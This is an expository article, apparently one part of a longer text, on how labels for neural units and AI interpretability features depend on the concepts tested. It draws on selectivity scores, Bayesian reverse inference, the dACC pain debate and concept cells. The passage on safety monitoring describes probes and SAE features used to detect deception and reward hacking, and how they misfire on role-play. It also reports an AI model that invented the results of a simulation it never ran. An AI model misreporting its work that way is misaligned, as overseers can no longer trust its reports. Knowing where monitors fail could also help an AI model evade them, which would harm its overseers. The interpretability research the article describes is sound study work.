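# Whether a unit's apparent specialization survives changing the concepts used to test it

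## What does it mean to say that a unit represents a concept?

Neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks often describe one small part of a brain or model by naming what it responds to. For example, they write about face cells, neurons for a particular actress, and features for deception or refusal. They usually say that the part "represents" the concept. Their evidence is usually that the part was more active when the concept was present than when certain other things were, but no laboratory can test every alternative.

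In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a feature inside a language model, a pattern of internal activity that comes and goes as the model processes text. The feature is active on deceptive messages but not on recipes, so the researcher names it "deception". A colleague then tests it on short stories in which one character lies to another, sarcastic product reviews, and newspaper reports of fraud trials. The feature is active on all of them, although nobody is trying to deceive the reader of a fraud report. The feature and its responses to the original texts haven't changed, but "deception" is now one of several possible interpretations. The feature might track dishonesty as a topic, or any gap between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes. If it had been inactive on the new texts, the evidence for the name would have been stronger.

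In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched for features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and named some of them after concepts such as secrecy, manipulation and "treacherous turns". They also warned against reading too much into the names, since a model can know about lies without telling any.

### Neurons, directions, probes and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which the network's layers revise one after another. The numbers a layer computes for an input are the layer's *activations*, and an *artificial neuron* is one position in such a list. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as firing when its value is above zero, and note that one neuron often fires for unrelated inputs.

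That jumble is one reason much recent work focuses on *directions* instead. If a layer holds 4,000 numbers, we can treat them as the coordinates of a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights, one for each number, and the activity along it is the weighted sum of those numbers. A single neuron corresponds to the direction with all the weight on one number.

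A *probe* is a direction that a researcher obtains by supervised training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to record a chosen layer's activations for many inputs and train a linear classifier to predict some property of the input from them. The researcher chooses the property in advance and supplies examples with and without it.

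A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) works without such examples. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction and each f is a number, zero or above, that gives the strength of that feature on this input. Training penalizes two things, errors in the approximation and total feature activity, so most of the f's end up at zero for any one token. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. The names come afterwards.

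Researchers can change a model's activations as well as read them. In *steering*, they add a direction to the activations or remove it from them while the model runs, and observe how the output changes.

Researchers have less complete access to brains. To record from a single neuron, an experimenter places a very thin electrode beside the cell and counts its brief voltage spikes. Researchers do this in people almost only when doctors have implanted electrodes for medical reasons, often to find the source of epileptic seizures. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygenation rather than spikes. These changes lag neural activity by seconds, and each measuring point pools a very large number of neurons.

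A *unit* here is anything whose activity a researcher reads as one number, such as a biological neuron, an artificial neuron, a direction or a learned feature. Its *label* is the short verbal description the researcher gives it.

### Where the label comes from

Researchers usually choose a set of concepts, record the unit's responses to examples of each, and name the unit after the concept that best matches its responses.

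The *concept vocabulary* is the full list of concepts used in the test. In the invented case, it had two entries at first, deceptive messages and recipes. The *stimulus set* is the actual texts, pictures or sounds. These are only examples of the concepts, and forty phishing emails cover only one kind of deception. The *contrast set* is whatever the test treats as "not the concept", which here was the recipes.

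The procedure labels a unit with the highest-scoring entry in the vocabulary, so it returns a best match even when the concept the unit tracks is missing from the list. Suppose the unit tracks dishonesty as a topic, and the vocabulary has no such entry. Every entry may score poorly, in which case the researcher leaves the unit unnamed. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues), which describes an early automated version of the procedure for image networks, acknowledges this limit. It is worse if an entry that overlaps with the missing concept scores well, because the researcher then confidently gives the unit the wrong name.

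Newer methods replace the fixed list of concepts with descriptions written by a language model. Researchers give the model the passages on which the unit fired most strongly and ask it to describe the unit in its own words. Those passages still come from a particular collection of text, and Feldhus and Kopf point out that the collection's conceptual range limits the descriptions. If the collection contains many scams and hardly any courtroom reporting, "deception" and "dishonesty as a topic" fit the passages about equally well. The collection therefore acts as an implicit list of concepts, which is harder to inspect than an explicit one.

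For most labels, the test items that matter are *near neighbours*, concepts that share wording, setting or appearance with the claimed concept but are distinct from it. If a unit labelled "deception" does not activate on recipes, that rules out very little, because recipes have little in common with deception. Role-play is a near neighbour. A model that plays a con artist on request produces false statements, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it may not intend anyone to believe them. The paper treats some test scenarios as ambiguous on this point, so researchers cannot yet say with confidence whether some items belong with the concept or in the contrast set.

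### Four claims under one label

"This unit represents deception" can mean any of the following.

1. Response: the unit responds to deception.
2. Preference: it responds to deception more than to the other concepts tested.
3. Exclusivity: it responds to nothing else.
4. Use: the system uses the unit's activity as a sign of deception.

The response claim is easy to satisfy. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a broad sense of "representation", common in machine learning, in which an internal state represents anything it carries information about. They point out that one state then represents many things at once. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one equally represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture. The response claim also doesn't specify how much of the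 concept the unit covers. A feature that fires on phishing emails still responds to deception even if it misses flattery, forged data and quiet omissions.

Most tests measure a unit's preference, which is always relative to what is being compared. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, show the difficulty with a toy example. An experimenter looks for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety in which ripe apples tend to be red and unripe ones green. A response to colour will then look like a response to ripeness. With a variety that can be green when ripe, the experimenter can hold colour fixed and test whether the response still carries any information about ripeness. If it carries none, it was a response to colour. They conclude that the verdict depends on which features the analysis includes.

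Pohl and colleagues put this in terms of information theory. Let s record whether a text is deceptive and r whether the unit fires. The entropy H(s) is the uncertainty about s, in bits, and the mutual information I(s;r) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once one knows r. They define

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

and both run from 0 to 1. On equal piles of deceptive messages and recipes, the invented feature scores 1 on both measures, because firing and deception coincide exactly. Now add the stories, the sarcastic reviews and the fraud reports, so that there are five equal piles, one of them deceptive, and the feature fires on four. H(s) and H(r) are both about 0.72 bits, I(s;r) is only about 0.07, and both scores drop to roughly 0.10. The unit is the same in both calculations.

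Exclusivity, the claim that a unit responds only to one concept, covers every possible input, so no finite set of tests can prove it. Tests can make it more or less credible, and a few well-chosen examples of closely related concepts test it better than a thousand more unrelated texts, such as recipes. Exclusivity is also the claim readers most readily infer from a bare label. A reader who sees the label "deception feature" will tend to assume that deception is present whenever the feature fires.

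The word "specific" adds to the confusion because authors define it differently. Templeton and colleagues call a feature specific if the concept is reliably present whenever the feature is active. Pohl and colleagues define specificity as the share of the unit's variation that the concept accounts for. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) calls a response specific to one feature with respect to another if it still follows the first when the experimenter controls for the second. An advantage of this last definition is that authors must name the second feature.

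The claim that a system uses a unit's information is different, because it concerns what happens after the unit fires. A state can carry information that nothing downstream uses. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain area that carries information about an apple's ripeness only because activity spills over into it from the area involved in deciding whether to eat the apple. Correlations cannot distinguish the two areas, so Pohl and colleagues want causal evidence, ideally from changing the response itself while holding the stimulus constant. Harding applied a use criterion to language models in 2023. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that this criterion requires the system to use the information to perform a particular task. A unit might therefore count as representing deception when the model summarizes a novel but not when it writes to a customer.

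For artificial units, the natural intervention is steering, which gives evidence that a feature influences the model's behaviour. But researchers often push a feature to several times its highest observed value, and an effect at that strength does not establish what the feature's ordinary activity does in the model. Influence also does not show that the feature's label is correct. If adding a direction makes a model more secretive, the direction affects secretive behaviour, but it may also be active when the model processes a spy novel.

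### Three things that can change

A unit's label can fail on a second test because the list of candidate concepts has changed. If someone adds "fiction" or "fraud report" to the list, the new concept may fit the unit better than the original label. The label can also fail when the list stays the same but the examples of a concept change, as when one study represents "deception" with phishing emails and another with white lies between friends. In both cases the unit is unchanged, and only its description is in question.

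Changing the dictionary changes the units themselves, since the dictionary defines them. SAEs of different sizes, trained on the same model, divide its activations into different features. Templeton and colleagues describe a "San Francisco" feature in a dictionary of about one million entries that corresponds to two features in a dictionary of four million and to eleven narrower ones in a dictionary of 34 million. Before asking whether the feature kept its label, one must decide which of the eleven, if any, is its successor. Biological neurons do not raise this problem, because a neuron is the same cell whatever the experimenter believes about it. Probes are an intermediate case, because new test examples don't change a probe, but new training examples produce a new direction and so a new unit, even if it keeps the old name.

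### What rests on the label

Developers now use such units to monitor their models. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes have since become active safety monitors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a monitoring pipeline built on SAE features. The company listed concepts including deception, reward hacking (gaming the training score) and unsafe behaviour, and used contrasting pairs of examples to find a feature for each. It then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those on which a feature's peak activity reached the 99th percentile of a reference set.

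An automated filter removed groups of flagged transcripts in which the feature had fired because the model was only reading about the concept, or was writing fiction in which a character invoked it. The filter was needed because the features also fire on these closely related cases. People then read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts. An imprecise label mainly wastes time here, since the feature is used only to choose where to look.

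Other uses require more of the label, and the requirements differ. An alarm that stops a model automatically needs a unit that is close to exclusive to deception, or it will also interrupt novelists and fraud investigators. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), warn that deception probes can misfire on role-play and high-stakes vocabulary in honest text. Someone who concludes that a model was not deceiving anyone because its deception feature was quiet needs the unit to cover every form of deception that matters, which exclusivity does not establish. Templeton and colleagues found coverage (whether a feature fires on all the text that fits its label) harder to measure than exclusivity (whether the text fits the label when the feature fires). A developer who deletes a direction in the hope of making a model honest is relying on the use claim.

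Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that turns the activations at a single token into a sentence or two of English. The company used it while judging how far to trust its own alignment assessment, looking for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote. One readout indicated that the model had invented the results of a simulation it never ran. The tool doesn't choose from a fixed list of concepts, but its output is still a label for a pattern of activity, and a safety team that relies on it needs to know which other patterns would have produced the same words.

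## How do selectivity scores depend on what was tested?

Researchers who report that a unit prefers one concept usually give the preference a score. There are several scores to choose from, and all of them combine the unit's responses to the labelled concept with its responses to whatever else the experimenter presented. Two laboratories can therefore measure the same unit without error and still publish very different scores, because they compared the concept with different things.

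### The formulas

The sparseness index grew out of theoretical work on how many memories a network of neurons can store. Treves and Rolls proposed the original measure in 1991, and Rolls, Treves and colleagues (1997), in *Information in the Neuronal Representation of Individual Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, give it as

a = (Σr/n)² / (Σr²/n)

where r is the neuron's firing rate for each stimulus and n is the number of stimuli. In words, it is the square of the average response divided by the average of the squared responses. A neuron that fires equally for everything has a = 1, and one that fires for a single stimulus has a = 1/n. If a neuron is always either silent or firing at one fixed rate, a is simply the fraction of stimuli that make it fire.

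A high a means low selectivity, which is confusing, and some later authors subtract it from 1. Goltstein, Montijn and Pennartz (2015), in *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity in Mouse V1*, do this with a version that also handles negative responses. Their score has a ceiling of 1 − 1/n, so a perfectly selective neuron scores 0.75 on four stimuli and 0.99 on a hundred. Dividing by the ceiling removes that difference. It gives the normalized form that Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, use:

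S = [1 − (Σr/n)² / (Σr²/n)] / (1 − 1/n)

S is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every item and 1 for a unit that responds to one item only. It is the same whichever item that is, so a unit that responds only to recipes also scores 1. The *class selectivity index* instead compares the unit's favourite concept with the others:

class selectivity = (max − mean of rest) / (max + mean of rest)

Here max is the average response to the concept that drives the unit most, and the rest are all the other concepts tested.

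Both formulas use only average responses. Other scores also account for how much responses to individual texts or pictures vary around those averages. *d′* (d-prime) is the difference between the average responses to two groups of items, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. *Cohen's d* is the same ratio with the standard deviation pooled from both groups. The *AUC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen example of the concept gets a higher response than a randomly chosen item from the contrast set. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

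### One unit under three tests

Suppose a unit's average response is 10 to deceptive text, 9 to role-play, 8 to sarcasm and 7 to courtroom accusations. Its average response is 1 each to recipes, weather reports and computer code.

A researcher who compares deceptive text with recipes, weather and code gets responses of 10, 1, 1 and 1. Their mean is 3.25, which squares to 10.56, and the mean of their squares is 25.75. The ratio of these, a, is 0.41, so S is 0.59 / 0.75, or 0.79. The class selectivity is 9/11, or 0.82. Most readers would accept that the unit is specialized for deception.

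A colleague uses role-play, sarcasm and courtroom accusations instead and gets responses of 10, 9, 8 and 7. The square of the mean is 72.25 and the mean of the squares is 73.5, so S is only 0.02. Class selectivity drops to 2/18, or 0.11. If the test includes all six alternatives, both scores fall in between.

Cohen's d and the AUC also depend on how much the responses vary. The table assumes that responses to individual texts are normally distributed around each concept's average with a standard deviation of 2, and that every alternative contributes the same number of texts.

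| Alternatives to deceptive text | S | Class selectivity | Cohen's d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, weather, code | 0.79 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 0.999 |
| Role-play, sarcasm, courtroom accusations | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| All six | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.7 | 0.88 |

The unit is the same in all three rows. Its scores change with how similar the alternatives are to deception, because the unit responds with similar strength to similar things.

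The number of items has less obvious effects. Normalizing S fixes its end points, but scores between them can still change with the number of items. Suppose the researcher with the recipes adds more unrelated topics until there are 99 alternatives, and the unit responds to each of them at 1. Class selectivity stays at 0.82, since the average of the rest is still 1. S falls from 0.79 to 0.41, because the many small responses dominate the averages. A reader could mistake the drop in S for evidence that the unit is less selective than it first appeared, although every new item confirmed the earlier result.

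Adding items can also hide a problem. If the colleague keeps the three near neighbours and adds 97 unrelated topics, class selectivity climbs from 0.11 to 0.78, S from 0.02 to 0.57 and the AUC from 0.75 to 0.99, even though role-play still produces a response of 9. Comparing the favourite with the *best* alternative instead of the average one guards against this, and gives (10 − 9)/(10 + 9), or 0.05. Adding more alternatives can lower that figure but can never raise it. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, used a similar rule to choose cells to study, counting a cell as face-selective only if its best face produced more than twice the response of its best nonface picture.

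The AUC depends on the mix of texts in the contrast set but not on how common deception is, because it always compares one deceptive text with one other text. If nine in ten of the other texts are unrelated to deception and one in ten is a near neighbour, this unit's AUC is 0.97. Against role-play alone, it is 0.64. A researcher who draws the contrast set at random from a large body of text will usually get something like the first mix, which makes the unit look more selective, because most text is unrelated to deception.

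### Measured scores in the temporal cortex

Rolls and Tovee recorded from neurons in the temporal lobes of two macaques, in a region that includes the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage in the processing of visual objects. They used 68 pictures, 23 of faces and 45 of other things, mostly natural scenes, and had complete data for 14 neurons. For one cell, a was 0.58 over all the pictures, 0.66 over the faces alone and 0.81 over the nonfaces alone. The corresponding values of S, the normalized score, were 0.43, 0.36 and 0.19. Averaged over the 14 neurons, S was 0.36 for all the pictures, 0.19 for faces and 0.20 for nonfaces.

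These cells looked more selective on the mixed set of faces and scenes than on either half alone. A difference between a cell's responses to faces and to scenes contributes to its score only if the set contains both, so a laboratory that showed only faces would have called the average cell broadly tuned.

Subtracting the cell's spontaneous firing rate made an even larger difference. The cell in the example fired about 20 spikes a second when no picture was on the screen. When Rolls and Tovee subtracted this rate and set negative values to zero, the cell's a over the nonface pictures fell from 0.81 to 0.21, which takes S from 0.19 to 0.81. The cell hardly responded to nonfaces, so the subtraction left a few small increases among many zeros, which looks like sharp tuning. Rolls and Tovee put more weight on the absolute rates, partly for this reason.

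Sharpness of tuning seems to be partly a property of the neuron, not just a result of which pictures were chosen. Zhivago and Arun tested 99 inferotemporal neurons on eight silhouettes, including a camel, a lamp and a jeep, and on series of shapes that changed gradually from one silhouette into another. Neurons with high S on one series tended to have high S on another (the correlation was 0.70 for the pair they plot). A neuron's S on the silhouettes correlated at 0.90 with its highest S on any series, even after they left out the two silhouettes at the ends of that series. These correlations concern how neurons rank. Zhivago and Arun caution that comparing the size of S between two series may not be meaningful, because the steps in one are not necessarily equal to the steps in the other. The correlations also do not show what each neuron is tuned to, which is what a label is supposed to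 describe.

### Selective neurons and sparse populations

The word "sparseness" has a second use that is easy to confuse with selectivity. A score computed from one neuron's responses to all the pictures measures that neuron's selectivity, while a score computed from every neuron's response to one picture measures *population sparseness*. Goltstein and colleagues use the same formula for both, with n as the number of stimuli for selectivity and the number of neurons for population sparseness.

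The selectivity of single neurons and the sparseness of the population response can be at opposite extremes. If a hundred neurons all fire for the same picture and for nothing else, each neuron has S = 1, but the population response to that picture has S = 0. If only one of the hundred neurons ever fires, and it fires for every picture, the population response is always maximally sparse even though that neuron has no selectivity.

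Studies of inferotemporal cortex disagree about how the two compare in practice. Dong, Liu and Hu (2017), in *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, review data that Lehky and colleagues collected from 674 neurons and 806 images. The score there was kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and rises when a few values are extreme. It averaged 3.50 for single neurons across images and 12.51 for the population's response to single images. Some neurons are more active than others overall, which can make a population response look sparse for uninteresting reasons. Dividing each neuron's responses by its own average did not close the gap, however, and the population figure rose to 17.35. An earlier study by Franco and colleagues had found the two quantities to be equal. Dong and colleagues ran simulations in which each neuron responded to only a few images, and population sparseness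 came out higher in most of them, although kurtosis itself varied a great deal in some conditions. (How many things a neuron responds to is a further question, which neither score answers directly.)

The same distinction applies to sparse autoencoders. Their training penalty keeps few features active on each token, which is population sparseness, but the penalty does not guarantee that any given feature responds to only one concept.

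### From activity back to the concept

Selectivity scores summarize how a unit responds to concepts that the experimenter already knows are present. People who use a labelled unit usually want to do the opposite and infer the concept from the activity. Neuroscientists call this *reverse inference*, a term that Russ Poldrack popularized in 2006. Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. If difficult memory tasks, recognizing emotions and feeling pain each activate a region 80% of the time, then we can infer almost nothing from activity there about which of them is happening.

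We can get the right answer from Bayes' rule. Write A for "the unit is active" and c for "concept c is present". The probability that both are true can be written in two ways:

P(c and A) = P(c | A) P(A) = P(A | c) P(c)

Here P(c | A) is the probability of the concept given the activity, and P(A | c) is the probability of the activity given the concept. P(c) is the *prior* or *base rate*, meaning how common the concept is before we look at the unit. Dividing by P(A) gives

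P(c | A) = P(A | c) P(c) / P(A)

That leaves P(A), the overall probability that the unit is active. If exactly one of the concepts c₁ to cₙ is present each time, we add up the ways in which activity can arise:

P(A) = P(A | c₁) P(c₁) + P(A | c₂) P(c₂) + … + P(A | cₙ) P(cₙ)

The denominator sums over every concept in the vocabulary. If the researcher leaves out a concept that activates the unit, the denominator is too small and the favoured concept's probability is too high.

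Suppose we call the invented deception unit "active" when its response to a text exceeds 5. Given the scatter assumed above, it is active on 99% of deceptive texts, 98% of role-play, 93% of sarcasm, 84% of courtroom accusations and 2% of each unrelated topic. If the vocabulary contains only deception and the three unrelated topics, all equally common, a text that activates the unit has a 94% probability of being deceptive. If it contains deception and the three near neighbours instead, the probability is 27%, barely above the 25% we started with. With all seven concepts, it is 26%. Adding the unrelated topics brought S back up to 0.40 but did not make activity better evidence of deception, because the unit is almost never active on those topics.

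Now suppose that deception makes up 1% of texts, each near neighbour another 1%, and unrelated topics the remaining 96%. Activity implies a 17% probability of deception. If the near neighbours are missing from the vocabulary, the same calculation gives 31%. (For a deployed alarm, this probability is the share of alerts that are genuine.)

Omitting a concept does not change how the others rank, because their scores all share one denominator. Deception outscores recipes by the same factor however long the list is. So a researcher can often trust that a concept is the best of those listed, but still be badly wrong about its probability or about whether it is the best concept overall.

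### Is the cingulate cortex selective for pain?

In late 2015 neuroscientists began a public argument that depended on these two points. It concerned the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region on the inner surface of the brain above the fibres that connect its two halves. The dACC has roughly 550 million cells, but brain-imaging researchers often read its activity as one number and give it one label. This is a problem because the region is active in a great many experiments, and researchers had linked it to pain, attention, conflict between competing responses, and deliberate control of behaviour.

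Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, tried to settle the matter with Neurosynth, a database that Yarkoni had created. Neurosynth, which held 10,903 studies at the time, automatically collects the brain locations that published studies report as active, along with the words they use. The words stand in for mental processes, so a study that uses "pain" often enough counts as a study of pain.

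They began with 21 terms in four groups covering pain, executive control, conflict and salience (roughly, how much something stands out). Studies in all four groups tended to report activity in the dACC. When they ran the analysis in reverse, from activity to terms, only the pain terms covered most of the region. For a numerical comparison at eight points spaced along the dACC, they took one term from each group: "pain" (410 studies), "executive" (531), "conflict" (246) and "salience" (222). "Pain" was statistically significant at seven points, "conflict" at one, and "executive" and "salience" at none.

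When they looked beyond the four groups to the several hundred psychological terms in Neurosynth, "pain" had the highest Z-score at six of the eight points. At the seventh it came second to "clinically", and at the eighth the top term was "chronic pain". They concluded that pain was the best psychological description of what the region does. They also argued that earlier researchers had often mistaken a neighbouring motor area for the dACC, which might explain some of the confusion.

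#### Which terms they compared

Yarkoni objected within days that the main comparison set pain against only three rival groups, although Neurosynth contained more than 3,000 terms. Yarkoni compared this to asking people to choose their favourite colour from green, fuchsia, orange and yellow, then announcing that green is the only colour people like. The main comparison left out fear, learning what is valuable, and the control of automatic bodily functions such as heart rate, all of which other researchers had connected with the dACC. Lieberman and Eisenberger had mapped "reward" and some emotion terms in a supplement, where fear and distress showed smaller clusters in the dACC.

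The wider search through the database does not answer this objection, because it ranked terms by Z-score. A Z-score measures how strong the evidence for an association is, not how large the association is, and it tends to grow with the number of studies. When Yarkoni ranked terms by estimated probability instead, with every prior set to 50%, "pain" no longer ranked first at most places in the dACC. At one location, "experiencing" scored 86%, "pain" 82% and "empathic" 81%. At another, "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned" scored highest, at 78 or 79%, and "pain" scored noticeably lower.

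Lieberman and Eisenberger preferred Z-scores because probabilities estimated from a few studies are noisy and can be extreme by luck. This worry is fair for a term like "experiencing". But a noisy estimate for a rarely used term justifies withholding judgement rather than ranking "pain" above it. Yarkoni also compared pain directly with other topics, using only studies that belonged to just one of the two topics being compared. The dACC was active more often in pain studies than in studies of emotion or touch. Pain studies did not differ clearly from studies of fear, bodily control or salience, but Yarkoni warned that such tests have little statistical power, so the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence that the rates are equal.

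The authors replied on Lieberman's blog. They distinguished a strong sense of "selective", in which only pain activates the region, from a weak sense, in which pain activates it more reliably than "the other terms of interest". They had meant the weak sense and would have been content with "preferentially activated". They had left out fear and bodily control because they grouped them with pain as distress-related processes and wanted to test pain against cognitive alternatives.

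In a second post, *Still not selective*, Yarkoni (2015) argued that the weak definition makes selectivity far too easy to claim. A researcher who favours fear could compare it with a couple of weaker candidates, dismiss pain as uninteresting, and publish a paper calling the same region selective for fear. Yarkoni proposed a stricter definition, under which the region must be robustly associated with the function and only negligibly associated with all other readily available alternatives, and the analysis must include the main candidates in the literature.

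If fear and pain belong to one family, the label should name that family. Lieberman and Eisenberger came close to this in the same paper when they speculated that the dACC monitors threats to survival, including hunger and social rejection. That may be right, but it is a different claim from selectivity for pain and would need to be tested against its own set of closely related concepts.

#### Which base rates they used

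The other half of the dispute concerned P(c), the assumed share of studies in which a term appears. Neurosynth's standard maps set this to half for every term, but "pain" appeared in about 3.5% of studies and "memory" in about 16%. Lieberman and Eisenberger knew about this adjustment and warned that a value of 0.82 did not mean an 82% chance of pain.

If activity raises the probability that a study is about pain from 50% to 85%, the activity must be about 5.7 times as common in pain studies as in other studies. Starting from pain's real frequency of 3.5%, the same factor raises the probability to only about 17%. A term that appears in 16% of studies and has no connection with the region would have a probability of 16%, which is almost as high. Yarkoni's maps fit this arithmetic. The probability of pain peaks at 15 to 20% in a region outside the dACC, and is no more than 10% at most points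 within the dACC. With the real frequencies, the best single guess from dACC activity was "motor", which appeared in about 18% of studies.

In the letter *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues, including Poldrack and Yarkoni, reached a similar figure by hand. They took one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found to be pain-selective, identified 647 studies that reported activity within 8 millimetres of it, and classified the first 240 from their titles and abstracts. Pain was the topic of 12% and cognition the topic of half. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* gives some of the other shares: 19% for attention, 12% each for emotion and memory, and 8% for language. Wager and colleagues also pointed to single-cell recordings, in which only a small minority of dACC neurons respond to pain.

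The 12% figure is good evidence against reading dACC activity as a sign of pain, but weaker evidence about preference. If 19% of *all* imaging studies are about attention, then finding that 19% of the studies with dACC activity are about attention means the activity carries no information about attention. To judge preference, we would need the same hand count for studies without dACC activity.

*Reply to Wager et al* (Torre, Lieberman and colleagues, 2016) defended the use of "fair priors". The defence has some merit, because the frequencies in Neurosynth reflect what laboratories choose to study, and pain is surely a larger part of human life than of the imaging literature. Yarkoni had chosen the 50% prior for a related reason, since otherwise no pattern of activity could ever favour a rarely studied process over a common one. Yarkoni conceded that neither this prior nor one based on study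 frequencies is realistic.

Equal priors are reasonable for asking whether the region responds more to pain than to other things, but they are wrong for deciding whether people in a particular experiment were in pain, because that depends on how likely pain was in that experiment. Yarkoni noted that Lieberman and Eisenberger relied on the second kind of inference in 2003, when they took activity in this region during social exclusion as a sign that rejection and physical pain share a mechanism.

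Assuming equal priors does not justify calling the dACC "selective" for pain, because the rankings with "experiencing" and "aversive" at the top already used equal priors. The choice of terms was enough to undermine the claim, regardless of base rates. Yarkoni accepted that parts of the dACC, especially towards the back, are *preferentially* active in studies of pain. Some of this preference may come from stronger stimuli, because experimenters can reliably cause strong pain with a heated probe, while the pictures typically used to cause fear or disgust have mild effects.

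Testing the competing concepts on the same people can reduce such problems. In *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex*, Yao, Liu and colleagues scanned 23 adults during a threat of electric shock, a task with conflicting responses, and painful heat. They tested whether the region, which they call the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, serves a kind of control common to all three. They considered the existing evidence for this idea limited.

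## If a neuron answers to one picture in a hundred, how many things does it answer to?

Brain imaging pools the activity of so many cells that a region that seems selective could contain separate neurons for pain, fear and effort. Recordings from single neurons avoid this problem. Some of the most selective neurons found in people are in the medial (inner) temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for remembering facts and events.

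In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from neurons in eight epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. One unit in the hippocampus fired to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and did not respond significantly to any of the other 80 pictures the patient saw. A unit in another patient fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. Researchers now call such neurons *concept cells*.

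A more extreme idea is the *grandmother cell*, a neuron that responds to one person or thing and nothing else. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969, about a surgeon who removes the brain cells that encode a patient's mother and then moves on to grandmothers. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found any grandmother cells. Some of their units responded to two different people, and they had tested only a tiny part of what a person can recognize. They also thought they had found the cells too easily for them to be grandmother cells. If a cell responds to one of 10,000 concepts, a random hundred pictures has only a 1% chance of including that concept, so a half-hour session should almost never find it.

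### How the researchers found the cells

Each patient began with a screening session of about 94 pictures, showing famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, plus some images that the researchers chose after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times for one second, and the patient pressed a key to report whether it contained a human face. The researchers then ran a testing session, usually within hours, with three to eight new views of whatever had evoked a response.

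A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median number of spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded the unit's average baseline by five standard deviations. Of 993 units, about two-thirds were clusters of neighbouring neurons that the researchers could not separate. In the testing sessions, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. For 51 of the 132, the AUC for pictures of one person or thing against all the other pictures was higher than for any of 99 random groupings. Only eight responded to both a person and that person's written name.

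The Aniston unit's AUC was a perfect 1.00, but that score was calculated over pictures rather than concepts. An average testing session had 89 pictures, and most of them were repeated views of 14 people or things. The contrast set therefore covered far fewer concepts than the number of pictures suggests.

### What a hundred silent pictures rule out

Suppose a cell responds to a fraction p of all the concepts a person knows, and we test it on n of them, drawn at random. Each one fails to drive the cell with probability 1 − p, so

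P(no response to any of the n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A cell that responds to a fraction p of concepts has a probability of (1 − p)^n of staying silent on n random ones. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with silence. For n = 100, that is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 0.0295, so a cell that responds to about 3% of concepts would still be silent on a random hundred of them 5% of the time. If the person knows 10,000 concepts, 3% is 300 of them. For a cell that responded to exactly one of the hundred, the same reasoning gives a limit of 4.7%, or about 470 concepts.

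These are upper limits, and the true number could be far smaller. Showing this takes a lot of testing, because the limit is about 3/n, where n is the number of different concepts tested without a response. To get it down to one concept in 10,000, a researcher would need to test about 30,000 concepts without a response. At the usual pace of a hundred pictures in half an hour, that would take 150 hours, and the patients had their electrodes for only seven to ten days.

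*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) also reports adapting the screening pictures to each patient's background and preferences, because these neurons respond more readily to things that matter to the person. One unit fired to Prince William and Kate Middleton four weeks before the royal wedding. A set chosen this way probably evokes more responses than a random one would, so it overstates the fraction of all concepts that drive a cell.

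A random draw of a hundred concepts, however, would usually miss the ones most closely related to the unit's apparent subject. If 20 of the 10,000 concepts are closely related to Jennifer Aniston, the draw has only an 18% chance of including any of them. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, note that the Aniston unit later responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in a television series. So a cell can respond to a very small fraction of concepts and still have the wrong label.

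### Pooling the cells

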